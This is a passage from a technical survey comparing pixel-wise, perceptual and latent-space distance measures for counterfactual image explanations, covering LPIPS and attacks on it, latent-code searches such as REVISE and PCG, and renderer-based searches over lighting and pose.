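To find out what DreamSim depends on, Fu and colleagues removed or altered one property of the images at a time and measured how far its agreement with people fell. Flipping the reference picture had fairly little effect. Removing colour, shading or structure mattered more, and the foreground mattered more than the background. DreamSim should therefore penalise mirror images and modest changes of layout less than L2 does, but a new direction of light changes the shading and probably still incurs a substantial penalty. People also count pose and perspective as differences, so a distance trained on their choices will still penalise a new viewpoint. The low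 weight on the background also affects counterfactual searches. If a classifier responds to both an animal and the grass behind it, DreamSim penalises changes to the grass less than changes to the animal.

### Perceptual terms inside a counterfactual search

A distance that matched human perception perfectly would be close to zero for every adversarial example, because people can't see the change. The SSIM table shows this on a small scale. The faint noise in its first row is about as large as the change that flipped the linear classifier with 150,528 equal weights. Its L2 distance is 35 times smaller than that of darkening the picture, and its SSIM distance is about 66 times smaller. Replacing L2 with a perceptual distance therefore does nothing by itself to stop a pixel search from returning invisible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS in 2020 to limit the size of the change when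 generating adversarial examples. A search with a perceptual term still needs a robust classifier or a generative model.

The method of Sobieski and Biecek uses a generative model that splits an image into two codes. One is a short list of typically 512 numbers that holds most of the content, and the other holds fine details, such as the arrangement of single hairs, and stays fixed. They minimise

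f(x′) + λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

where f is the classifier's score for the original class. Their search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients:

1. Take one source image, alter its short code at random several thousand times, and generate a picture from each altered code.
2. Record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance for each picture.
3. Train a small network to predict these two numbers from the code.
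4. Use that network's gradient to find the direction in which the objective falls fastest.
5. For any new image, try 128 step lengths along the same direction and keep the picture with the lowest objective.

A single direction from one source image flipped the label of 96.0% to 97.5% of face photographs, depending on the data set and whether the target was age or a smile. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7% to 91.4% across five findings.

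In this search, LPIPS should mainly affect how far the image moves, not in which direction. The distance is at its minimum, zero, when the code is unchanged, so its exact gradient there is also zero. The same is true of a squared L2 distance, so swapping one for the other would not change the exact starting direction. However, the small network only approximates the gradient, so λ can still influence the direction in practice. Sobieski and Biecek tried seven values of λ on an example and chose 1. The label changed for values from 0.0625 to 1 but not for 2 or 4, and the pictures showed two visibly different kinds of edit.

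The diffusion method DiME combines a perceptual term with a pixel-wise one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to the original up to step 60 of a 200-step process and then steer the denoising with the gradient of

λ_c · L_class + 30 · L_perc + 0.05 · L1

L_perc is the perceptual loss between the estimated clean image and the original. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS with VGG as a generalisation of perceptual losses. The program tries 8, 10 and 15 for λ_c and fails if none of them changes the label.

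Jeanneret and colleagues added the L1 term, which compares the still noisy image with the original, to improve their L1 evaluation score. They kept its weight low so that it would not noticeably affect the explanations. Both terms remain in later versions of the method, including the one in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) and the masked version by Guo and colleagues.

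Neither paper reports an experiment that swaps LPIPS for L1 or L2 and keeps everything else the same, which would show what the perceptual term contributes. Jeanneret and colleagues varied how they computed the classifier's gradient, the starting noise and the classification weight. They credit the perceptual loss for the surprising result that guided images had a better FID (50.2) than images the diffusion model noised and restored without guidance (53.2). But the unguided run also lacked the classifier and L1 terms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the perceptual term.

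The closest substitute is a comparison of whole methods. Sobieski and Biecek list these results for small face photographs, taking the figures for ACE and DiME from earlier papers:

| Method and closeness term | Smile: flip rate, attributes changed | Age: flip rate, attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, L1 | 97.6%, 2.94 | 96.2%, 3.20 |
| ACE, L2 | 96.1%, 2.77 | 95.6%, 2.94 |
| DiME, perceptual loss and a little L1 | 97.2%, 3.72 | 99.0%, 3.13 |
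| Sobieski and Biecek, LPIPS | 97.2%, 2.62 | 96.0%, 3.31 |

The methods with perceptual terms have no consistent advantage on either score. However, the methods differ in their generators and in the information they use about the classifier, which could hide a real effect of the distance. The flip rates for ACE with L2 also conflict with those in *MaskDiME*, so differences of a few points mean little. Smiles and age are also poor tests of the main complaint against pixel distances, since changing either one doesn't require a change of lighting or viewpoint.

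### Searches that exploit the distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so adversarial changes can mislead it too. *E-LPIPS* demonstrates two ways for the distance to go wrong.

The first attack moves a photograph as far as possible towards an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original below that of a slightly noisy copy. On average over 30 photographs, the result was about 16 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy was, and it looked very different. The second attack makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible while keeping the L2 change small. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the resulting images looked almost the same as the originals, but their LPIPS distance from the originals was on average 3.1 times the typical distance between two different photographs in the data set.

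The first attack has the same form as a counterfactual search with a distance budget. Both keep d(x, x′) below ε, but the attack optimises for closeness to another photograph and the counterfactual search optimises for the target class. A counterfactual search with an LPIPS budget can therefore produce the same kind of image unintentionally. The second failure makes the closeness term reject some edits that a person would consider tiny.

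These errors are less likely to appear when LPIPS is used only to measure finished images. The process that produced the images did not use LPIPS, so they will rarely differ in exactly the ways it mismeasures. An optimiser, however, follows the gradient of the distance towards changes that it penalises little. For this reason, *E-LPIPS* calls the use of such a distance as a training loss "a potential adversarial situation".

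The curvature of LPIPS around an image shows how far an optimiser can change the image without increasing the distance much. Small changes of the same L2 size have the same squared L2 distance in every direction, but the LPIPS distance was about 112 million times as large in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive. Some of that range is desirable, because people are more sensitive to some changes than to others, but the first attack shows that many changes that barely increase LPIPS are plainly visible.

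The E-LPIPS distance reduces both problems. It applies the same random transformation (such as a shift, a flip, a change of brightness or a reduction in size) to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the result over many such transformations. It also randomly switches off a small share of the network's activations and uses more of its layers. Against E-LPIPS, the first attack reached only 3 times the L2 distance of the noisy copy, and the ratio between the penalties in the most and least penalized directions fell to about 25,600 in a simplified version. E-LPIPS agreed with human judgments as well as ordinary LPIPS did. For a search, one random transformation per step is usually enough, and computing the distance with its gradient takes about 20% longer. Because both images receive the same transformation, a difference in lighting between them is still penalized.

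Later attacks succeeded against many more distances. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which all raters agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They altered the closer image, too faintly for people to notice, until the distance ranked it as farther. All the distances they tested were vulnerable, including older ones without neural networks. In one example, a root-mean-square change of about 2 grey levels was enough to reverse LPIPS's ranking. Changes computed against LPIPS could also mislead distances whose parameters the attack did not use. A second learned distance is therefore a useful but not fully independent check on an LPIPS counterfactual.

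Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, showed that DreamSim has the same weakness and built a replacement with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's outputs, using layers that can never increase the L2 distance between two inputs. If δ is any change to the first image, the resulting distance satisfies

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The guarantee also covers rankings. If the distances from the original to images A and B differ by a margin M, no change to the original smaller than M/‖f(A) − f(B)‖ in L2 norm can change which one is closer.

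This rules out the second kind of failure, in which an invisible change produces a huge distance, but not the first, which is the one a counterfactual search exploits. Even a distance that is zero for every pair of images satisfies the inequality. The guarantee also covers only small changes. The distance can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once ‖δ‖₂ reaches 2, and a uniform shift of 1.3 grey levels in a 224 by 224 picture is enough for that. LipSim may still resist the first attack better than DreamSim, but only experiments could show it. The same question arises for distances computed from a robust classifier's features.

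### The case for staying with pixels

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) chose L2 over a perceptual distance in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, which studies classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions. Like Boreiko and colleagues, they object to generative models because using one means explaining one black box with another. LPIPS is also a black box, so they left it out of their search and used it only as one of several evaluation scores. They add that their method can use any distance, and that L2 did slightly better than the other interpretable ones they tried.

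The search changes a scan that the classifier labels healthy until the classifier labels it diseased. It starts with the diseased image nearest to the scan in L2 distance. A separate tool has already found which pixels of that image were enough for the "diseased" label. The search places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the values inside it step by step towards the values of those pixels. If the label doesn't change before the distance reaches a limit, the search tries a larger rectangle.

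Transparency is a strong argument for L2 here. An auditor who wonders why an edit did not appear can calculate its L2 distance by hand and compare it with the limit. With LPIPS, the edit may be missing because a network trained on everyday photographs responds strongly to some feature of a brain scan, and the auditor would have to investigate that network as well. Kelly and colleagues use no generator, so LPIPS would have introduced a second opaque model.

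L2 also does less harm here than in an open search, because the rectangle keeps the edits local and so largely prevents the faint, picture-wide noise that L2 favours. L2 can still affect which diseased image is chosen as the nearest. Two scans with similar tumours but different overall brightness may be far apart in L2, so the program may borrow values from a less relevant scan with matching brightness.

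The argument is weaker for a method like DiME, which already relies on a diffusion model, so adding LPIPS makes it only slightly more opaque. A perceptual distance also doesn't have to be a trained network. SSIM is a short formula, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces a distance that works without a neural network or training data. It solves a weighted least-squares problem, a standard way of fitting a linear formula, on the images themselves. An auditor can inspect every step of that calculation, though predicting which edits it will favour is harder than for L2.

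## Searching in latent space with robust feature distances

A counterfactual search can vary an image in one space and measure closeness in another. For example, it can vary pixels and compare network features using LPIPS, or vary a generative model's latent code and compare pixels.

Suppose a generator draws the street scene from a code of two numbers. Raising the first from 0 to 1 darkens the whole picture by 30 levels, giving dusk, and raising the second from 0 to 1 lights the lamp of 12 by 12 pixels. Dusk is now easy to reach, because the search has to find one number instead of 150,528 that happen to agree. But if the search still penalizes pixel-wise distance, dusk has an L2 distance of 45.6 and the lit lamp 10.4, as before, so the search returns the lit lamp.

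### Latent codes with a pixel price

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, combined the two choices in this way. Their method, REVISE, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an input into a code and a decoder G turns the code back into something close to the input. The program encodes the original x and then changes the code z in small steps to reduce

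L(G(z)) + λ · d(x, G(z))

until the label flips. Every candidate comes out of the decoder, but d compares it with the original in the input space.

Most of the REVISE tests used loan and medical records, but one used portraits, with λ at 0.01. It compared a hair-colour classifier trained on the usual photographs with one trained on a set in which every black-haired person was male and every blond person female. When REVISE changed the hair colour, the prediction of a separate gender classifier also changed significantly more often for the second hair-colour classifier than for the first. The search had exposed the second classifier's link between hair colour and gender. Showing this link involves changing the whole face, which a search over single pixels would struggle to do.

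The closeness term may have had little effect. When Joshi and colleagues raised λ from 0.00001 to 10 on the loan records, the average distance from the original stayed at about 3,607, while the average move in the code grew from 0.007 to 0.48. One likely reason is that an autoencoder never reproduces its input perfectly, so the decoded copy differs from the original before the search begins. If this error is large, it obscures the distance that the search adds. Users of such a method should therefore decode the unchanged code first and compare the counterfactual with that picture as well as with the original.

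### Searching without a distance

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) drops the distance penalty. The method adjusts an image's latent code in a generative model to raise the classifier's score for the target class, and stops when the classifier is very confident. One kind of generator, the normalizing flow, is a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse. It gives every image one code with as many numbers as the image has values, so in principle the search can still reach any combination of pixel values, including static.

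The choice of coordinates still changes where the search goes. The Jacobian J contains the rate at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. If g is the direction in pixels that raises the target score fastest, a step in the code follows Jᵀg, and the picture moves by JJᵀg. If the decoder stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks another by the same factor, and the classifier responds equally to both, the picture moves 10,000 times as far in the first direction as in the second. A trained generator stretches the directions in which its training images vary a lot and shrinks those in which they hardly vary, such as random noise.

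If the generator were linear and the entries of the code were independent with equal variance, JJᵀ would be proportional to the covariance matrix of the images. The L2 distance between codes would then be the Mahalanobis distance, under which dusk was a smaller change than the lamp when pixels varied together. Real generators are nonlinear, but the linear case is the best reason to hope that searching over codes will make lighting changes easier to find.

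Without a distance penalty, the number of steps limits how far the search moves from the input. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) ran plain descent in an autoencoder's latent space on census records with 13 variables. After 50 steps, the search had flipped 99% of the predictions, at an average L1 distance of 2.97. After 150 steps, the flip rate was the same, but the average distance had risen to 3.65.

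*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) defends leaving out the distance term because the term limits how far the search can reduce its main loss, and moving through a flow's latent space always stays on the learned manifold. That limit is unwelcome in many uses, but a counterfactual needs it to stay close to the original image.

The learned manifold can also differ from the real one. Pegios and colleagues built a curved surface of data points with a hole in the middle and trained a flow on it. The flow represented the hole poorly, and counterfactual paths passed through it. A smooth, invertible mapping can't turn a solid cloud of codes into one with a true hole, only into one with a region that contains few points.

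### Distances on compressed codes and on features

Searching in a compressed latent space does not by itself prevent adversarial changes. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) ran an ordinary gradient search on the autoencoder codes used by latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, and it made only imperceptible, adversarial changes. An autoencoder that reproduces images faithfully can also reproduce faint patterns. The changes became more meaningful when the search also used a diffusion model, which has learned what typical codes look like.

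LDCE adds noise to the original image's latent code and steers the denoising with two gradients, one from the classifier for the target class and one for the distance between the decoded image and the original. The classifier's gradient can still contain adversarial patterns, so LDCE filters it. For each patch of the code, it compares the gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model itself would change the image into the target class. If the angle between the two is too wide, it sets the gradient for that patch to zero.

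This makes the method usable with ordinary classifiers, but the filter can hide a real fault in the classifier. The "granny smith" classifiers of Boreiko and colleagues responded to watermarks. A diffusion model that doesn't associate apples with watermarks would probably disagree with the classifier about the watermark patches, so the watermark would not appear in the counterfactual.

A distance on features is the other way out of pixel space. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences*, first solve the problem among the classifier's own features and then look for a picture that has them. For each feature, they compare its distribution in the original class with that in the target class. In their example of turning a 9 into a 4, feature 10 has nearly the same distribution for both digits, while feature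 16 is usually larger for a 4. They add this difference, as an importance weight, to a Mahalanobis distance:

d(e, e′)² = (e − e′)ᵀ (Σ + β · R) (e − e′)

Here e and e′ are the two lists of features, Σ is the Mahalanobis matrix, R holds the importance weights on its diagonal, and β sets their strength. A larger weight in a distance increases the penalty for changing a feature. As written, the formula therefore adds the largest penalties to the features that best separate the two digits, which seems at odds with the purpose of finding them.

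To turn the chosen features into a picture, the program searches a generator's latent space for an image whose features match. This last step brings back a pixel-wise penalty, the squared L2 distance from the original image. The penalty does little harm on centred MNIST digits, the only images tested, because their lighting and viewpoint hardly vary.

*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) presents PLACE, a method that keeps the counterfactual close to the original by penalising both the L2 distance between their latent codes and the LPIPS distance between the images. A third term favours codes that are likely for the target class under a normalizing flow.

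| Method | What the search varies | Where it measures closeness |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | An autoencoder's code | Input space |
| Diffeomorphic counterfactuals | A generator's code | Nowhere |
| LDCE | Latent diffusion codes | Decoded picture |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Features, then a generator's code | Features, then also pixels (L2) |
| PLACE | An autoencoder's code | Code (L2) and LPIPS |

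The likelihood term is a weaker safeguard against poor images than it sounds. In a test on smiles, the flow assigned the codes of PLACE's counterfactuals an average log-likelihood of −1,951, and those of REVISE, which has no such term, a higher average of −1,909. Yet REVISE's images were much worse, with an FID of 443 against 124 for PLACE.

### Charging a latent move for what it changes

An L2 distance between codes has an obvious weakness, which is that the scale of a code is arbitrary. If the dusk dial ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same darkening would be 100 times as long. A pullback metric removes this dependence by charging each small move in the code for the change it causes further along:

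1. Nudge the code by a small amount Δz.
2. Decode it, and note how much every pixel value has changed. For a small nudge the change is J·Δz.
3. Square these changes and add them up. The total is the charge, ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz, and the matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric.

With the two dials, the matrix is

| | Dusk dial | Lamp dial |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk dial | 2,083 | −25 |
| Lamp dial | −25 | 108 |

The entries 2,083 and 108 are the squared L2 distances of the two full edits. The −25 is negative because one dial darkens the lamp's pixels and the other brightens them, so the edits partly cancel. Turning both dials by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 0.01 × (2,083 + 108 − 2 × 25), or about 21.4.

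Pulling a pixel-wise distance back to latent space therefore penalizes the same changes as it does in pixel space. A search that follows the resulting metric multiplies its gradient by the inverse of the metric's matrix, which shortens steps in directions that change the pixels a lot. If both dials raise the "night" score at the same rate, plain gradient descent turns them equally, while this search turns the lamp dial about 16 times as far as the dusk dial. The search moves away from dusk even though the generator can draw it coherently.

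The penalty can be computed from features instead of pixels. Step 3 then runs the pictures from before and after the nudge through a network and adds up the squared changes in its features. Suppose a full turn of the dusk dial moves the features by 1 and a full turn of the lamp dial moves them by 5. The penalties are 1 and 25, so the search now favors the dusk dial. This result depends on how strongly the network's features respond to light, which the method doesn't specify.

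Pegios and colleagues tried two kinds of metric, one based on pixel-type distances and the other on the last layer of the classifier under study. Their decoder also estimates its own uncertainty, which grows away from the training data. The metric penalizes changes in this uncertainty, which discourages paths from crossing gaps in the data. On the census records, after 100 steps, the version without classifier features reduced the average distance to the nearest training record from 0.33 to 0.06, while the flip rate fell from 99% to 96%. The only real data they tested was tabular. Faint patterns can greatly change the features of ordinary image classifiers, a problem that hardly shows up in tabular data.

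### A path to a real dog and back

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), a method by Zaher and colleagues, measures the distance between images using the features of a robust network. The classifier PCG explains is a separate, ordinary network, but the robust network still influences which counterfactual image it produces.

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points when every small move has a charge. PCG represents it as a chain of codes z₀ to z_T, where z₀ is the code of the original and T is usually 10. Its energy is, up to a constant,

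E = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ are the features in layer k of the robust network and wₖ divides by the size of the layer. Squaring makes an even path cheaper than a jerky one. Covering a feature distance of 4 in two steps of 2 costs 4 + 4 = 8, while standing still and then jumping costs 16.

To turn a cat into a dog, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It encodes the cat and a real picture of a dog, any dog, and places the other codes on a straight line between them.
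2. For 200 steps it moves only the codes in between, to reduce the energy. This gives a smooth path from the cat to that dog.
3. It then releases the end of the path and adds the classification loss at that end. For 300 steps it reduces the energy plus λ times this loss, so here a larger λ pushes harder towards "dog".
4. Every 50 steps it multiplies λ by 5, starting from 0.0001. It also looks along the path for the picture closest to the cat that the classifier already labels "dog", and makes this the new end. It then fills the shortened path with new points in between.

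The fourth step, which Zaher and colleagues call re-anchoring, moves the dog image back towards the cat image without losing the dog label. The rising weight, λ, also matters. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% of the paths still ended in the target class, because the energy term pulled the endpoint back to the original. With λ fixed at 4, 87% did, but the average LPIPS distance was 0.51. With the rising schedule, 95% still ended in the target class, at an LPIPS distance of 0.21.

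The result depends little on which dog the search starts from. When the search was run from 15 different dogs for each cat, the finished pictures differed from one another by only about a fifth as much, in LPIPS, as random pairs of dogs do.

### The scores on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on AFHQ, a dataset of cat, dog and wild-animal faces. All five searches used the same StyleGAN2 generator, a network that produces sharp images from a single code. In the table, "Pullback" refers to the Zaher group's versions of the searches by Pegios and colleagues.

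| Method | Pixel L1 | Pixel L2 | Robust-feature distance | LPIPS | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 98% |
| Distance-free descent | 1.31 | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 92% |
| Pullback, pixels | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 96% |
| Pullback, classifier features | 0.93 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 94% |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 95% |

REVISE, which penalizes L2 distance, has the lowest L2 distance but nearly the highest feature distance. PCG's images are farther from the originals in L2 but much closer by the two network-based measures. The same reversal occurs on human faces and plant leaves.

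REVISE's changes are between five and six times as spread out as PCG's, measured by the ratio of squared L1 to squared L2 distance, computed from the averages in the first two columns. An L2 penalty favours faint, widespread changes even when a generator produces the image.

REVISE also had a poor LPIPS score in the smile test of Lenkiewicz and colleagues, with a distance of 0.95 against 0.21 for PLACE. Its L2 distance was larger too, at 265 against 93. The low L2 distance it had on animal faces therefore seems to depend on the generator and the settings, while the poor LPIPS score appeared in both studies.

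The size of PCG's lead depends heavily on how distance is measured. To keep the test separate from the search, Zaher and colleagues measured the robust-feature distance with an Inception-V3 network that the search had not used. But this network was also robust, and robust networks tend to respond to similar features, so the score still favours the kind of geometry that PCG optimises. On this measure, the pullback search with classifier features is 5.6 times as far from the originals as PCG. On a similar distance computed with an ordinary VGG-16 network, the figures are 0.65 and 0.53, a ratio of only 1.2. PCG still comes first on that distance and on LPIPS, but the fivefold gap appears only when a robust network measures the distance.

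Both feature distances also extrapolate from the original image, multiplying the whole pixel change by how fast each feature changes with the pixels at that image. This is accurate for small changes but may be quite wrong for large ones, such as turning a cat into a dog.

Some of the scores vary for reasons that are hard to trace. One of them is the semantic margin, which measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real pictures of the target class than to pictures of other classes. PCG's average margin is 0.74 in the main comparison but 0.42 in a later table that should use the same default settings. PCG ranks first with either value, since the best rival's margin is 0.05 and REVISE's is −0.48.

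### What the metric can take credit for

PCG differs from the competing methods by using a robust metric, optimising a whole path, and starting from a real image of the target class instead of from the original image. None of the competing methods was tested with a real target-class image as its starting point, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the metric.

Zaher and colleagues also ran the distance-free search on a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, which gives a rough idea of how much robustness helps without the path. The search's average LPIPS distance fell from 0.89 to 0.41, compared with 0.23 for PCG in the same test. Robustness alone thus closed nearly three quarters of the gap, but the resulting counterfactuals explain a different classifier.

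Zaher and colleagues' explanation of the metric is also doubtful. They write that it heavily penalizes directions that robust training suppresses, such as adversarial noise, but the formula implies the reverse. The penalty is the squared movement of the robust features, so it is almost zero for a change that the robust network has learned to ignore. If the generator could draw a cat with faint noise that the ordinary classifier labels "dog", that picture would have very low energy and low loss. LipSim's guarantee does not rule out such pictures either.

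PCG probably avoids adversarial solutions near the cat because its generator can't easily produce arbitrary noise and its search starts from a real dog. The search approaches the class boundary from the dog's side and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it may never come near those solutions. This design is sound, but it makes the result depend on the search path as well as the objective. A longer or more aggressive search with the same metric might do worse.

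Zaher and colleagues present PCG as a counterexample to Browne and Swift's claim that no distance can separate explanations from adversarial examples. PCG produces recognisable changes where searches with other distances failed, but it relies on much more than its metric, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a distance alone would be enough.

### Pose, light and the limits of the generator

A robust feature distance could in principle penalize changes in lighting and viewpoint only lightly, and PCG has a generator that could produce them. In their published results, however, Zaher and colleagues praise their counterfactuals for keeping pose, lighting and background while the ears, muzzle and fur change. They count it as a fault when a pullback search returns an animal in a different pose, and they list shifts in illumination among the flaws of paths computed with ordinary features.

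For a classifier of cats and dogs this is reasonable, because pose shouldn't matter. But if the classifier relied on pose, an output with a changed pose might be the right explanation, and this evaluation would give it a lower score. They didn't test a classifier with a known dependence on lighting or viewpoint, or measure how far the robust features move when only the light changes. That measurement is needed to choose between the two dials.

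The starting example is a real dog, which usually differs from the cat in pose and lighting as well as species, so the first path mixes all three. Re-anchoring then selects the point on the path that is closest to the cat but already labeled "dog". If the classifier relies on lighting, some of the dog's lighting may remain, but so may other differences that changed at the same point along the path. The user can't tell from a single picture which of these differences were necessary for the label.

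The search is also limited to images the generator can produce. A generator trained on well-lit portraits of animals can't produce a dog at night, however small the distance penalty. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair a poor generator, and that the robust features are trustworthy only for images similar to those the robust network was trained on. Training a generator took them about 140 hours on an H100 processor for each data set. Generating a counterfactual of 512 by 512 pixels then took 3.4 minutes, twice as long as the distance-free search but less than the 5.7 minutes of the pullback search, which has to invert its metric at every step.

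The range of generators keeps growing. *CounterFlow* (2026), for example, builds its counterfactuals with flow matching, a newer way of training a network to turn noise into images. A new generator changes which images the search can produce, but researchers still have to choose which differences from the original image to penalize.

### An anchor in the codes

C-VCE, a concept-based method by Oueslati and colleagues, measures closeness in the codes of a latent diffusion model and lets the user specify the change. Its denoising network contains a concept layer, which estimates properties such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy code and uses these estimates to continue denoising. To make a counterfactual, the user overrides an estimate, for instance by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.

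A second force holds the copy near the original. At each step the program works out which noise it would have to remove to arrive exactly at the original's code, and this pulls the result back. Mathematically the pull is the gradient of a squared L2 penalty between codes, divided by the amount of noise that remains:

‖z_t − a_t · z₀‖² / (2 · (1 − a_t²))

Here z_t is the current noisy code, z₀ is the original image's code, and a_t is the share of the original that the noise schedule keeps at step t. The penalty is the Gaussian prior from the discussion of pixel penalties, now centred on a code. As the noise disappears, a_t approaches 1 and the penalty grows without limit, so on its own it would restore the original.

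To prevent this, the program computes how strongly each position in the code affects the chosen concept and makes a mask of the positions whose effect is more than a tenth of the largest. Only the concept steers the denoising inside the mask, and only the anchor steers it outside. Oueslati and colleagues describe the anchor as soft, but with the mask in place it is closer to all-or-nothing, because it doesn't penalize changes inside the mask and allows almost none outside it.

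They compared C-VCE on smiles with a latent version of the diffusion method by Augustin and colleagues:

| | C-VCE | Latent version of the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Average L1 distance | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Average L2 distance | 0.0389 | 0.0428 |
| Flip rate | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Pictures in which a face detector failed | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Identity preserved | 94.5% | 95.1% |

C-VCE stays closer to the original image and damages fewer faces than the older method, but it flips the classifier's decision slightly less often. Strengthening the older method until it flipped the decision for every image produced glowing teeth and white patches.

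In a harder test, both methods had to add a beard to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in the training photographs. The older method flipped the label in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage, because C-VCE leaves the face nearly unchanged instead of adding an implausible beard. For someone auditing a classifier, it can be a serious drawback. C-VCE will almost never generate the image needed to test whether the classifier would treat a woman differently if she had facial hair, and this limit comes from the generator's training data, not the classifier.

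A similar limit applies to lighting. Users can only override concepts labelled in the training set, so they cannot change the direction of the light if a face data set is labelled only for smiles, beards and age. Even with a label for light direction, the mask would have to cover nearly the whole picture for the lighting to change. That is possible when the concept depends about equally on every region, but when a few regions dominate, as when a shadow falls across a nose, the anchor restores the original lighting everywhere else.

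## Searching over lighting and pose directly

A 3D graphics program has the controls that a generator's latent code lacks. It takes a list of scene parameters θ, such as the direction and colour of each light, the position of the camera and the angles at which an object stands, and computes the image a camera would record. Such a program is a renderer. With a renderer R in front of the classifier, the search becomes

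minimise L(R(θ′)) + λ · d(θ, θ′)

The classifier still receives only pixels, but the search changes θ′, and the closeness term compares two lists of scene parameters.

If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, rolling the camera by five degrees switches about 1,100 pixels between black and white, an L2 distance of 57. In a finely striped picture, the L2 distance would be several times larger. If d measures the camera's roll in degrees, the distance is 5 for both pictures. Similarly, dusk can be represented by changing one number, the strength of the sun.

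### Four searches for errors

Between 2018 and 2021, four groups ran searches of this kind to find errors in classifiers. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), Liu, Tao and colleagues searched over lighting and shape. They described the light arriving from all directions as a sum of 49 smooth patterns for each of three colours, which gave them 147 parameters to adjust. Their renderer was differentiable, meaning it also computed how fast each pixel changes with each parameter. They combined these rates with the classifier's gradient to work out how to adjust the lighting, and usually needed fewer than ten steps. In one case, the change in lighting made ResNet-101 label a T-shirt "miniskirt".

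They then found that lighting was also a weakness on real photographs. They took 500 photographs of oranges under projected light patterns, and a network trained on the CIFAR-100 image set labelled only 4.6% of them correctly. Adding rendered training images with random lighting raised this to 40.4%, and using lights found by the search raised it to 65.8%. Random lighting alone accounts for more than half of the improvement.

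For shape, they moved more than 10,000 points on an object's surface. This has the same problem as changing pixels, because a limit on each point separately allows thousands of faint dents that nobody would describe as a new shape. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compare the effect to altering the object's texture. A 3D scene therefore helps only if it has few parameters or if the points have to move together.

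Alcorn and colleagues described the pose of a single object with six numbers: three angles and three position coordinates. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic and showed the images to Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time. It correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of the images with random poses. They also started from correctly labelled poses and changed one number at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians over starting poses and objects.

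| What changed | Smallest change that caused an error | Share of random changes that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 10.31° | 69% |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 8.02° | 83% |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 9.17° | 81% |
| Horizontal position | 2.0 pixels | 42% |
| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance from the camera | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture | 81% |

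Each number comes from only 100 tries, so the true minima may be smaller. On the other hand, the starting poses were random, and those the network labelled correctly lay in small pockets surrounded by errors. An object in an ordinary pose can probably change more before the network mislabels it, since the same network correctly labelled 83% of renders from ordinary viewpoints.

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) posed the general problem of finding the smallest change π to the scene parameters θ for which the classifier's answer to the rendered image R(θ + π) differs from its answer to R(θ). They adapted three standard pixel attacks to change scene parameters instead of pixels. The attacks cut the accuracy of the classifier VGG-16 on rendered objects from 98.6% to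 between 48.5% and 65.7%, depending on the attack, while 30 people still named the objects correctly 98% of the time.

The LPIPS distances in this experiment were still large, averaging 0.27 for aeroplanes and 0.60 for buses under the most effective attack. A search that used LPIPS as its closeness term would have penalised these turns heavily, although people had no trouble recognising the objects.

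Sampling rotations evenly, up to 43 degrees either way, lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, further than any of the three attacks did, but took about five times as many trials to find an effective example. Because there are so few parameters, someone without a differentiable renderer can still search them.

Unfamiliar poses could explain many of these errors. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled this out by training networks on about half a million renders, with the camera and lights drawn evenly from fixed ranges, and then searching only within those ranges. Each scene had ten camera parameters and eleven for each of up to four lights. Their method, CMA-Search, uses no gradients:

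1. It draws a group of random parameter lists close to the original.
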